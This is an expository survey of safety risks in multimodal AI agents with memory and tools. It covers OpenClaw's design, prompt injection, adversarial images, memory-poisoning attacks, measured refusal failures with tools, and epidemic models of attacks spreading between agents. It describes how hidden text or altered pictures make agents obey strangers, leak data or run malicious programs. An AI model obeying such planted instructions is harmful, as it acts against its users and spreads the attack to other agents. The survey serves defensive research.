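# Safety risks in systems of multimodal AI agents with memory and tools

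## What a multimodal agent consists of and how agents are connected

A multimodal AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and turns the model's output into actions. A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text, and a multimodal model also accepts images. The program gives the model standing instructions, a memory and tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Agents form a multi-agent system when they receive one another's outputs as messages, images, files or changes to a shared environment. Developers have built agents that write software together and agents that operate smartphone apps, and researchers have proposed agents for teams of robots. Safety researchers study what a single agent does by mistake or under attack. In a group, they also need to study how a fault in one agent can spread to others and how the group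 can fail even when each agent works properly by itself.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) lists four abilities that these agents combine: receiving instructions, capturing images, retrieving histories from memory and deciding which tools to use. Instructions reach the model as text, some from the user and some from the system prompt, which starts every input and sets the agent's role and rules. Both are in the same input as everything else the agent has read, so only position, formatting and training distinguish the passages that have authority from the rest. Images pass through an encoder, a network that converts them into numbers the model can process alongside words. An agent can then use a screenshot, for instance, to find the button it should press.

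Agents need a memory because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. The program stores earlier exchanges and puts them back into the input. When they no longer all fit, the program uses retrieval, which compares the stored items with the current query and adds the best matches to the input. The model uses tools by writing structured text. For a question about the weather, it might write `{"tool": "weather", "city": "Oslo"}`. The program recognises the format, runs the weather function and adds the result to the next input. The model only produces text, and the functions the developer has connected determine what that text can do.

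### A chat between two simulated agents

Gu and colleagues define an agent as G = (M, R; H, B), where M is a multimodal model, R is a retrieval module, H is a text history and B is an image album. In most of their simulations, M is the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023. Usually every agent in a simulation runs the same model, and the agents differ only in their role descriptions (such as name, personality and hobby) and the pictures initially in their albums. H and B are fixed-length queues. By default, H holds three question-and-answer pairs and B holds ten pictures. When a queue is full, each new item replaces the oldest one.

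In every round, the simulation randomly divides the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs each questioner with an answerer. One printed example is a harmless chat between Arvene, a lion whose hobby is music, and Omarquy, a lazy deer who likes nature.

1. *Plan.* Arvene's model receives its text history, its role description and the names of the ten pictures in its album, though none of the pictures, together with an instruction S₁ to select one. In symbols, the plan is P = M([H_q, S₁], ∅), where q marks the questioner and ∅ the absence of an image. The plan names the "hanging terrarium".
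2. *Retrieval.* R converts the plan and each picture V in the album into vectors of length one and returns the picture with the highest score, Enc_text(P) · Enc_image(V). The two encoders come from CLIP, a model whose training gives a picture and a fitting caption similar vectors.
3. *Question.* With the picture now in its input, along with a second instruction S₂, the model writes a question, Q = M([H_q, S₂], V): "What is the plant in the hanging planter?"
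4. *Answer.* The picture and the question go to Omarquy, whose model writes A = M([H_a, S₃, Q], V). The answer is that it is a small potted plant with green leaves.
5. *Storage.* Both agents add the pair [Q, A] to their text histories. Omarquy alone adds the picture to its album.

So Omarquy sends a picture and a question, and Arvene sends back an answer. They don't share anything else in their memories, including the plan and the role descriptions. Arvene keeps the terrarium picture, so both agents have a copy after the chat, and Omarquy can pass on its copy in any later round in which it asks the questions.

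The procedure has no step where the answerer can refuse to store what it receives. It also doesn't check that the picture from step 2 is the one the plan named in step 1. The plan affects the choice only through the CLIP scores, so if another picture scores higher against the words "hanging terrarium", that picture is sent instead. In simulations, a single altered picture has spread this way through nearly a whole population of agents.

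The four parts do not include tools, which Gu and colleagues represent only as text. In one experiment, the agents write strings in the format of a function call, and the accompanying sample function only prints a line. These simulations therefore measure what agents write, not whether a real program would have acted on it.

### OpenClaw, a widely used agent of 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source program that people use to run a personal agent on their own computer or a rented server. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) dates its release to November 2025 and reports more than 330,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The owner chooses the model. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial of six OpenClaw agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are far more capable than LLaVA-1.5.

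An OpenClaw agent's character and rules are kept in ordinary text files in a folder called the workspace. AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona and its limits, USER.md what the agent should know about its owner, and TOOLS.md notes on local tools. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program inserts these files into the system prompt on the first turn of each new session. Shapira and colleagues, who worked from the documentation for version 2026.2.9, say it does so on every turn. On both accounts, an edit to one of the files affects every later session, so the difference hardly matters for safety. The agent can make such edits itself, including to its own operating instructions.

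Long-term memory consists of text files too. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that the model remembers only what the agent saves to disk. A file named MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and the program loads it when a session starts. Dated daily notes hold the detail, and the agent has to look up all but the most recent with a search tool that matches both meaning and exact words. Before the program condenses a long conversation to save space, it runs a silent turn that reminds the model to write down anything important. A scheduled background job called dreaming later moves notes that have proved useful into MEMORY.md. The job leaves out material of untrusted origin, and the program does not automatically load files it has recorded as untrusted into the context. These safeguards do not make the contents of memory binding, and the overview points out that a note about a required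 approval does not enforce it.

The agent can also start work without receiving a message. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a wake-up that comes every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic log-ins). Each time, the program instructs the model to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word and the owner sees nothing. The checklist is a normal file that the agent can edit on request, so a single added line may become an instruction that the model receives 48 times a day at the default interval. Separate scheduled jobs run at fixed times, such as a briefing at seven in the morning. Shapira and colleagues found both mechanisms buggy, and tasks often failed to run. Even after they repaired the set-up, their agents did not use either mechanism to pursue a goal without explicit instructions.

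OpenClaw connects the agent to WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Signal, iMessage, Slack and other messaging services, where people other than the owner may be able to write to it. The agent gains further abilities from skills, which Wang and colleagues break down into a description of when to use the skill, instructions for the model, and supporting material such as scripts. When an owner installs a third-party skill from the marketplace, the model reads text written by a stranger, and the agent may run that stranger's code.

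The agent also has shell access, so it can run commands on the machine as a person at a terminal would. It always has tools for reading, writing and editing files and for executing commands, subject to a policy the owner can set. On a personal computer, the agent can by default reach all local files, credentials and services. Shapira and colleagues kept their agents off personal machines by giving each one a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits what the agent's actions can affect. OpenClaw's default instructions also let the agent do some work without asking, including reorganising its memory files, updating MEMORY.md and uploading its own changes to a code repository.

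OpenClaw and the simulated agent have the same basic structure. In both, a model with fixed weights reads stored material, retrieval selects some of that material by similarity, and outside content can enter the store and be retrieved later. Their storage rules differ considerably. The simulated agent's album stores every picture the agent receives, regardless of the model's output, and drops each one after ten newer pictures arrive. OpenClaw's memory files hold text, and the model's own output largely determines what is written to them. An odd message may therefore never be stored, but a line that is stored can remain indefinitely.

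OpenClaw agents also have features that the simulation lacks. They run commands, send emails and rewrite the instructions they will start from next time, and they may do this while their owner is asleep. Each of these features gives an attacker more to target, and researchers have already attacked OpenClaw agents in tests.

### Ways of connecting agents

The pattern of connections determines which agents receive a faulty message and how soon. Random pairing, as in the simulated chats, is the simplest pattern to analyse because each agent is equally likely to meet any other. Many of the simulations by Gu and colleagues use 256 agents, so each round consists of 128 chats, and any two agents have a 1 in 255 chance of meeting in that round. They present this arrangement as a proof of concept. Deployed agents probably mix much less evenly, because they mostly deal with the same few people and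 programs.

In a system with a coordinator and workers, one agent divides a task, hands out the pieces and merges the results. The workers need not exchange anything directly. When they don't, one worker's error reaches the others only if the coordinator passes it on, so the coordinator is a natural place to check for errors. A fault in the coordinator is the most serious kind, because an error in its instructions can reach all the workers at once.

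In a chain, each agent's output is the next agent's input. One agent might write a specification, a second the code and a third the tests. ChatDev, which Gu and colleagues mention among earlier systems, comes close to this. Its agents have different roles and take a program through the stages of software development by conversation. Errors pass down the chain, and a later agent often sees only the finished product of the one before it, without the information that would expose the mistake.

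In a shared channel, every member can read every post, so a single post can influence several agents at once, and their replies become input for one another. Shapira and colleagues put four of their agents on one server of the chat service Discord and two on another, together with the agents' owners and, in some cases, other people. Sharing a channel also makes oversight easier, because the humans in it see the same posts as the agents.

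Agents that share a workspace can pass information to each other without exchanging messages. They read and change the same files, code repository or calendar, so one agent's output reaches another when the second agent reads it. That can be days later, when the first agent is no longer running. Unless the system records authorship, the agent reading the text cannot tell whether it came from the owner, another agent or an outsider.

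Real systems combine these patterns. The agents on the Discord servers also had email accounts, so a private message could become a note in an agent's workspace and influence what that agent later posted to the group. Applying a result from random pairs to such a mixture requires further argument.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial images

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training should prevent. For example, if a company has trained its model never to swear, a user who gets it to swear by asking for a drunken pirate's lines in a play has jailbroken it, though the effect is minor. Researchers disagree about why training leaves such gaps, and Gu and colleagues cite two explanations. Wei and colleagues attribute the gaps to a conflict between the goals of capability and safety, and to a mismatch between a model's pretraining and its later safety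 training. Carlini and colleagues see them as part of a general weakness of neural networks, which perform poorly on inputs designed to mislead them.

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that an agent reads, which the agent then obeys as if it came from its user. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise a web page and encounters hidden text with a different objective. For example, a recipe page might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to end every summary with a poem about otters. The poem is harmless and breaks no safety rule, but a stranger's text has displaced part of the user's request. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may therefore still be open to injection. The instruction can also appear as legible writing in an image.

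An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model respond the way they want. A computer stores each pixel as brightness values between 0 and 255. Somebody with access to the model can calculate which small changes to these values push its output in a chosen direction, until it describes the terrarium picture as a grand piano while a person still sees a terrarium. In one variant of their attack, Gu and colleagues changed each value by at most 8 or 16 steps. In another, they altered only a thin border of the picture. Attackers do not always need access to the target model. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which images crafted on open models also misled Google's Bard.

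An adversarial image is also a jailbreak if it produces a response that safety training should have prevented, and a prompt injection if it makes an agent follow a stranger's instruction. An image that only makes a model mistake a terrarium for a piano is neither.

### Telling interaction failures from individual ones

A failure in a group of agents is due to interaction if it disappears when the same agent works alone on the same task. The agent keeps the same model, instructions, tools and initial memory, and only the other agents' contributions are removed. If an agent in a shared channel deletes the wrong file, and deletes it again when it receives the same request in private, the fault lies in that agent. By contrast, two agents that each answer every message politely may thank each other until somebody switches them off. Testing either agent by itself would not produce this loop, because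 an agent talking with a person stops when the person stops.

The comparison has to be repeated, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. If an agent fails in three of twenty runs in a group and three of twenty alone, there is no sign of an interaction effect. Some tasks, such as negotiation, cannot be done alone, and for these the closest substitute for a solo run is a partner that follows a fixed script.

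Many attacks also involve both a single agent's weakness and a failure that depends on other agents. An agent that misbehaves when it receives an adversarial image would generally do the same if a person gave it the image directly, so that weakness belongs to the single agent. However, the image's spread to albums the attacker never touched depends on the other agents.

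## What goes wrong in a single agent with images, memory and tools

To compare a group of agents with a single agent, we need to know how often agents fail alone. Researchers have mostly measured this for one ability at a time, and "failure" means something different in each test. In tests with images, it usually means that an agent does what an attacker wants. In the main study of tools, it means that a model answers a harmful request from its own user, with no attacker present.

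### Images on web pages and screens

An agent that browses the web sees pictures uploaded by strangers. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of altering one such picture. They used VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum, and wrote 200 tasks in which the user and an attacker have different goals. The attacker is an ordinary member of the site, such as a seller, and can alter only the picture in their own listing, by at most 16 of 256 brightness steps. The picture takes up less than 5% of the page. In some tasks, the attacker wants the agent to misjudge a product's colour or price. In others, the attacker wants it to add the product to the basket or leave a comment.

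Some of the agents use a captioner, a smaller model that describes each picture in words for the main model. Captioners often have public weights, so an attacker can calculate which pixel changes will produce a chosen caption. This attack succeeded in 67% of tasks against an agent built on GPT-4V and in 31% against one built on GPT-4o. In the GPT-4o agent, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text, so most of those captions failed to make the main model do what the attacker wanted.

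Attackers did much worse without access to the agent's internals. Wu and colleagues optimised images on several public CLIP encoders and relied on them also working against GPT-4o. These images succeeded in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and in 10% when it worked from the screenshot alone. Text that the attacker typed into the listing succeeded in 40%. All these rates assume that the agent sees the attacker's material, because every task started on the page that contained it.

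Agents that operate a whole computer can run programs as well as click on products. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked such agents in a test environment called Windows Agent Arena. A parser marks the buttons and text on each screenshot, and a model from the Llama 3.2 Vision family writes commands that the computer executes. The researchers altered a picture that covered about a seventh of the screen, as part of a desktop background or a social media post. To succeed, the picture had to make the model write an entire malicious program word for word. They used two programs, one that exhausted the computer's working memory and one that opened a pornographic website.

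Aichberger and colleagues first optimised pictures for one request and one screenshot. These always worked on that pair but never on a new screenshot. They then optimised pictures over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together. On held-out requests and screenshots, the new pictures succeeded every time when the model always output its most probable next word, and in 75% to 90% of attempts when it sampled with normal randomness. A picture optimised for three Llama models worked on all three but failed on a fourth from the same family. The attacker therefore needs access to the internals of the model that the victim uses.

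This requirement is easier to meet when companies build their agents on public models. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) altered a product photo by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps so that it drew most of the model's attention, the internal weighting that sets how much each part of the input affects the output. Shopping agents choosing among five products picked the attacker's product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20%, the rate expected by chance, when the photo was unaltered. The attack also worked on further-trained versions of the public models, although the attacker had no access to those versions. A filter for harmful behaviour would probably miss the attack, because the user did ask the agent to buy a product.

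Closed models may be less protected than the 10% figure from 2024 suggests. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks which did not use the models' internals had success rates of 69.2% and 76.5% on models it lists as Claude-4.6 and Claude-4.7. However, those tests covered models rather than agents, and many attacks that make an agent misread a picture can still fail to cause a harmful action. In the GPT-4o agent, attacks succeeded on 92% of captions but only 31% of tasks.

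### Tools and the loss of refusal

Tools can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when nobody has tampered with its input. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 models responded to the same harmful requests when they answered directly and when they could use tools first. A typical request pairs a photo of a pickpocket at work with the question "How can I do this?" The tools let a model zoom in, list the objects in the picture, read any text in it or run code on it, with a high limit on the number of uses. The requests came from three public benchmarks with nearly 8,000 picture-and-question pairs in total.

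The table gives each model's refusal failure rate, averaged over the three benchmarks. This rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers without refusing or warning of the danger. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 97 of 100 sampled responses.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 16.8 | 2.3 |
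| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.1 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1 | 31.4 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 | 39.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.5 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6 | 41.0 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 3.2 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7 | 51.3 | 12.6 |
| AdaReasoner | 66.3 | 71.2 | 4.9 |

Every model did worse with tools on every benchmark, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The 68.7% in the paper's abstract is the largest relative increase, which came from GLM-5V-Turbo going from 24.9% to 42.0% on one benchmark. Responses to individual requests changed in both directions. On another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 171 requests only when it had no tools and 60 only when it had them.

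Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate after it, and that describing those results distracts the model from judging the request. When they replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture, the failure rate barely changed, from 34.0% to 34.2%, so the cause is probably not what the tool reveals. Repeating the original question and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the procedure also discarded the model's first answer and made it try again without tools.

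They also found more failures in runs with more tool calls. The extra calls may result from not refusing, since a model that refuses can stop inspecting the picture sooner. The basic effect also appeared outside their own set-up. Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of the requests in its normal mode and 48.2% in its built-in Agentic Vision mode.

The tools in these tests only examined pictures, and the harm consisted of text. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, tested for harmful actions instead. They ran OpenClaw, Hermes and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code in sandboxes, and a program checked the record of tool calls and the final state of files and accounts. An agent that only promised to leak a password did not count as having failed. The average attack success rate reached as high as 93.9% when the attacker wrote the user's messages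 and also planted commands in tool results. This attacker is very strong, since they can converse with the agent and adapt to what it does. The figure does not measure how often a stranger who controls only a single web page would succeed.

### Memory that misleads

An agent's memory can contain bad advice even if nobody put it there deliberately. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 questions about health, finance, privacy and four other areas, each paired with a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries. The misleading entries are mostly true, but they omit a caveat or generalise from one success. For example, a note that coffee relieved somebody's migraine can lead the agent to overlook medical caution. Another 83 cases involve tools such as email and a web shop, and the memory holds records of earlier jobs. Some of those jobs went through without problems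 despite an unsafe step, such as sharing a document without checking who should have it.

Each case has three rounds of related requests, and the agent's answer from each round enters its memory before the next. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution. Averaged over nine models and both kinds of task, the memory misled the agent in 75.9% of cases in the first round. By the third round, the rate was 80.1% without this user and 87.8% with it. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer versions have since replaced all three.

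These rates alone cannot show that memory caused the unsafe answers, because a model might give the same answers without it. Xie and colleagues therefore compared some of the models with and without memory. On the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27.3% in the first round without memory and 67.0% with it. Qwen3-32B went from 50.5% to 85.2%. Memory made a large difference for both models, but the test removed good and bad entries together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the bad ones.

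On the tool tasks, by contrast, the benchmark documents serious failures but gives little reason to attribute them to memory. Qwen3-32B failed 78.3% of the tasks in the first round without memory and 77.1% with it, and 89.2% in the third round in both conditions. The other model tested, a larger Qwen3, showed no clear harm from memory either. The failure rate rose over the rounds even without memory, probably because the later tasks were harder.

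Telling agents to treat stored advice critically reduced first-round failures on the questions from 76.2% to 55.5% on average, but barely helped with the tool tasks. Letting the agent correct its own memory worked better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate on the questions fell from 67.0% to 19.0%, though it could also search the web in this condition, which may account for part of the improvement.

### Planting a memory on purpose

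In MemEvoBench, the researchers wrote the misleading entries straight into memory. An attacker needs a way to get such entries in, and normal use can provide one. *MemMorph* (2026) describes an earlier attack, MINJA, in which an ordinary user's conversations with the agent implant harmful records. MemMorph's own attack uses poisoned memories to influence which tool an agent picks, so the attacker need not tamper with the tools or their descriptions. The paper also points out that many modern agents process experiences before saving them, so the attacker's wording may not survive, a difficulty that earlier attacks ignored. In OpenClaw, for example, the model largely determines what goes into the memory files.

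Attackers can also corrupt an agent's memory through pictures, without writing any text. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) presents two attacks on agents that store images. In both, the attacker does not see the memory's contents. The first replaces the picture of a real event with an altered version. The accompanying text stays the same, but the numerical form of the picture used for retrieval shifts, so the agent recalls the memory in response to the wrong questions. The second introduces a picture on a new topic, and the agent later recalls an event that never happened. Because the text and picture do not contradict each other in this second attack, a consistency check at the time of storage would find nothing wrong.

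A planted memory changes an agent's actions only if the agent retrieves it and then follows it over the user's goal. *MemVenom* (2026), which attacks web agents with multimodal memories, treats these as separate problems. To solve the second, it combines imperceptible changes to an image with faint text that the model can read. Both convey that the stored material takes priority over the user's goal.

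### How the abilities compound

Together, these weaknesses let an attack start with a picture and end in a tool call days later. Suppose a shopping agent saves product photos to compare prices over time, and one seller has altered a photo.

1. On Monday, the agent visits the seller's page and stores the photo. Nothing visible happens.
2. On Thursday, the user asks for a similar product, and retrieval puts the photo into the model's input.
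3. The model treats the photo's hidden content as an instruction and writes a tool call.
4. The program executes the call, which might order the wrong product or send the user's address to the seller.

Anyone checking Thursday's session would find a reasonable request and a picture from the agent's own memory. The web page that supplied the picture is no longer part of the session, so a filter that only inspects incoming web content would have nothing to inspect. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute such chains to a common cause: content that should remain data gains control over the agent at one boundary, for example between the agent and its tools, and the damage then spreads to other boundaries.

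The attack can also fail at each step. The agent may never retrieve the photo, or the model may ignore it, as GPT-4o ignored most of the false captions. Memory partly offsets this by giving the attacker more attempts. If a stored item triggers a harmful action with probability p each time the agent retrieves it, and the retrievals are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in n retrievals is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and 20 retrievals, the chance is 64%. The true figure would usually be lower because real retrievals are not independent, and a model that ignores an item once will often ignore it again in similar circumstances. Still, a test that shows the agent a picture once may understate the risk from a picture that stays in memory.

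### From one agent to several

In all of these tests, the output goes to a user, a website or a computer, not to another agent. A success rate of 83.7% therefore measures how reliably a photo steers the agent that sees it. The attack would spread only if the first agent's output also attacked a second agent, and a purchase does not do that. Aichberger and colleagues point out that their pictures could make an agent share the post that contains them, which would expose other people's agents to the attack, but neither of their two malicious programs does this.

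These tests also don't establish whether other agents would catch an error. Wu and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their agent includes an evaluator, a model that reviews the finished attempt and can require a second one. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator saw an honest caption of the attacker's picture, but rose to 36% when it saw the same false caption as the main model, because it accepted more bad attempts and rejected some good ones. The evaluator helped only when its information was independent of the attacker, which is often not the case for agents that share a channel or a folder.

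Experiments on groups of agents need a single-agent baseline with the same model and tools. Claude Opus 4.6 working alone fails to refuse 13.6% of the harmful requests in the three refusal benchmarks without tools, and 18.1% with image tools. If a group of agents running the model with those tools failed to refuse 18%, comparing the group with the 13.6% baseline would wrongly attribute the effect of the tools to interaction between the agents.

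## Mathematical models of harm spreading between agents

The number of agents an attack eventually reaches depends on its success rate against a single agent, but also on how often agents meet, how reliably they pass the harmful content on and how soon they lose it. Epidemiologists use equations to calculate the size of an outbreak from rates like these, and most models of harm spreading between agents adapt those equations.

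### The epidemic equation

Gu and colleagues model the random pairwise chats in their simulations. A carrier is an agent whose album contains the adversarial image, and c is the share of agents that are carriers. The transmission rate β is the chance that a carrier that is asking the questions passes the image to an answerer that lacks it. The recovery rate γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. A carrier counts as infected when it produces the harmful output, which happens with probability α, so the share of infected agents is αc.

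The number of new carriers in a round follows in four steps.

1. N agents hold N/2 chats.
2. The questioner is a carrier and the answerer is not in a share c(1 − c) of these chats.
3. The image passes across in a fraction β of those cases, so an average chat creates βc(1 − c) new carriers.
4. The whole round creates (N/2) × βc(1 − c) new carriers, which is βc(1 − c)/2 as a share of the population.

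The factor of one half is there because only questioners send pictures, and a carrier asks the questions in only half of its chats. Over the same round, a share γc of the population loses the image. The share of carriers in the next round is therefore

c_{t+1} = c_t + βc_t(1 − c_t)/2 − γc_t.

This ignores chance variation, which is small when there are many carriers. Treating the change as continuous gives the differential equation

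dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

When β is greater than 2γ, the solution is an S-shaped curve. With r = β/2 − γ for the initial growth rate, K = 1 − 2γ/β for the plateau and c₀ for the starting share, it is

c(t) = K / [1 + (K/c₀ − 1)e^(−rt)].

The share of carriers reaches a plateau when as many agents receive the image as lose it in each round. For β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the plateau is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. A population of 1,000 agents would then have 750 carriers, and in each round 75 agents would receive the image and 75 would lose it. The starting share affects only how long the population takes to reach the plateau. A population that starts with 90% carriers falls to 75%.

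If β is at most 2γ, the image dies out. A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, asks the questions in half of those rounds and passes the image on with probability β each time, so while carriers are rare, each creates an average of β/(2γ) new ones. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, and an outbreak can grow only if it is above 1. In the example it is 4. At the threshold, the image dies out very slowly. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, a population that starts with 50% carriers still has about 8% after 100 rounds. A defence can work by lowering β or raising γ far enough, though Gu and colleagues leave open how to build one.

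The equation also predicts how fast the image spreads. If every attempt succeeds (β = 1) and no agent recovers (γ = 0), the continuous formula gives 2 × ln(9 × 999,999), or about 32 rounds, to go from one carrier in a million agents to 90%. The round-by-round recurrence gives 38, because carriers multiply by at most 1.5 per round, compared with about 1.65 in the continuous version. Since the agents chat in rounds, 38 is the better estimate.

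Making the population a thousand times larger adds only about 14 rounds by the formula, or 17 by the recurrence, because the number of carriers initially grows by a constant factor each round. Gu and colleagues did not test this directly at full scale. To save computation, they started their million-agent simulation with 1,024 carriers, which skips the growth from one carrier to a thousand.

### Why recovery slows as carriers multiply

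γ is constant in the equation, although Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may change from round to round. In their simulations, γ depends on album length. An agent stores a new picture only when it answers, which happens every second round on average. A picture in an album of length L therefore lasts about 2L rounds, and γ is roughly 1/(2L). For an album of two pictures, γ is about 0.25 and the plateau is at most 50%, even if β = 1. Yet in the simulations with two-picture albums, more than 90% of agents were misbehaving by around round 23.

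A likely reason is that carriers resupply one another. When most agents are carriers, an agent about to lose its copy will probably receive a new one first. This explanation is an inference from the storage rule, and Gu and colleagues do not give it. It can be made exact if each picture that an agent receives is the adversarial one with probability βc, independently of the others. The agent is then free of the image only if all of its last L pictures were harmless, so the plateau satisfies

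c = 1 − (1 − βc)^L.

For L = 2 and β = 0.8, this gives a plateau of 94%, compared with 37.5% for constant recovery. At the 94% plateau, 2.5% of carriers lose the image in each round, a tenth of the estimated constant rate.

Resupply does not change the threshold. When carriers are rare, an agent rarely receives a second copy, so the image still spreads only if β exceeds 1/L, which equals 2γ. The original equation is therefore a reasonable guide to whether an image will spread, but it can greatly underestimate how far.

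Gu and colleagues compare their equation with simulations of 16,384 agents, and the curves match. However, the simulations use preset values of β and γ, so the match confirms the mathematics but doesn't test whether real albums lose pictures at a constant rate.

The storage rule also makes an outbreak less likely to die out early, because a ten-picture album cannot lose the image until ten newer pictures have arrived. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.05, the γ value for an album of this size, about 0.3% of outbreaks that begin with one carrier die out, compared with about 8% if losses were purely random.

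### Populations of unlike agents

The equation also gives every agent the same β. Suppose instead that half the agents have a retrieval system that never selects the image, while the others pass it on with probability 0.8. The average β is then 0.4, and with γ = 0.1 the plateau falls from 75% to 50%. The resistant agents still become carriers, because they store whatever they receive. If at least three quarters of the agents were resistant, the image would die out, which would protect the other agents too.

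For more complicated mixtures, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a next-generation matrix. Each entry is the number of new cases that one case in a model family causes in another family or in its own, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue serves as the reproduction number. The paper warns that this number has to be estimated for each deployment and cannot be taken from a benchmark that measures harm after one step. It also points out that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. Ten agents that fail on the same day may therefore have received the same faulty update rather than infected one another.

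Agents running the same model can differ in how many others they infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced which agents infected which others in an attack that spreads through agents' memories. A few agents caused most of the infections, and the top three directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. Total infections grew roughly linearly because the reproduction number fell below 1 as the pool of uninfected agents shrank. The median time between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was 10 time steps for every model, mainly because of how often the schedule gave agents a turn. Scheduling can therefore affect the speed of an outbreak as much as the model does.

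### What changes on a fixed network

Random mixing is probably the least realistic assumption, and it greatly affects how fast an image spreads. If a million agents form a ring and each talks only to its two neighbours, an image that starts with one agent can reach at most two new agents per round, one at each end of the infected stretch. Reaching 90% of the ring takes at least 450,000 rounds, compared with 38 under random mixing.

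Projections for real agents often assume near-random mixing. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies an epidemic model to 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each of which contacts five others per cycle. It assumes that 5% of infected agents recover per cycle and takes the attack's success rate from experiments, where it was 84% for the most compliant model. For that model, infections approach a plateau of about 97% of agents within seven or eight cycles. The number of contacts and the near-random mixing are also assumptions. If most OpenClaw agents deal only with their owners and a few regular contacts, the attack could spread far more slowly or stop within small groups.

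To model a specific network, researchers describe it with an adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 wherever one agent's output reaches another and a 0 elsewhere. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use such a matrix to follow a false claim through a team of agents. In each round, every agent that has adopted the claim has a chance β of passing it along each of its outgoing connections, and a chance δ of dropping it. The claim initially grows if

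βρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A) is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of A in absolute size. If every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) is simply k. Hubs raise it considerably. For a coordinator connected in both directions to 100 workers, ρ(A) is 10, although the average agent has only about two connections.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. Xie, Zhu and colleagues planted an error in two software frameworks with a coordinator and workers. When the coordinator received the error first, it reached every agent in both frameworks. When a worker received it first, the average infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because the error could reach the remaining workers only through the coordinator.

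However, the threshold is of limited use for small teams. In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero because nothing returns to an earlier agent, so the criterion predicts no growth for any β. Yet in the chain that Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested, 92% of the agents adopted the error. It could reach the end by passing from each agent to the next, without multiplying. For the coordinator network, they fitted a δ of zero, and with no recovery the criterion predicts growth on any network that contains a loop.

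The effect of extra connections on how an error spreads depends on whether they add communication or divide a fixed amount of it. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) compare the two cases. In the first, every connection carries a fixed amount of exposure τ, and if an exposed agent adopts the error with probability q, the reproduction number is qτρ(A). Each added connection gives the error another opportunity to spread. In the second, each sender divides a total budget b among its recipients, and the reproduction number is qb however many recipients there are. The simulations by Gu and colleagues are closer to the second case, because an agent has one chat per round regardless of how many possible partners it has.

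When exposure per connection is fixed, adding neighbours makes an agent more accurate but makes errors harder to contain. Niu and colleagues calculate that an agent deciding by majority vote needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time, if each opinion is independently right 65% of the time. In their example of 32 agents with τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, a network in which every agent has the same number of neighbours can meet this target and contain errors with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent. If q is 2/3, no network can do both. Real agents often share a model and make the same mistakes, so they would need more than 16 neighbours to reach the same accuracy, if they could reach it at all.

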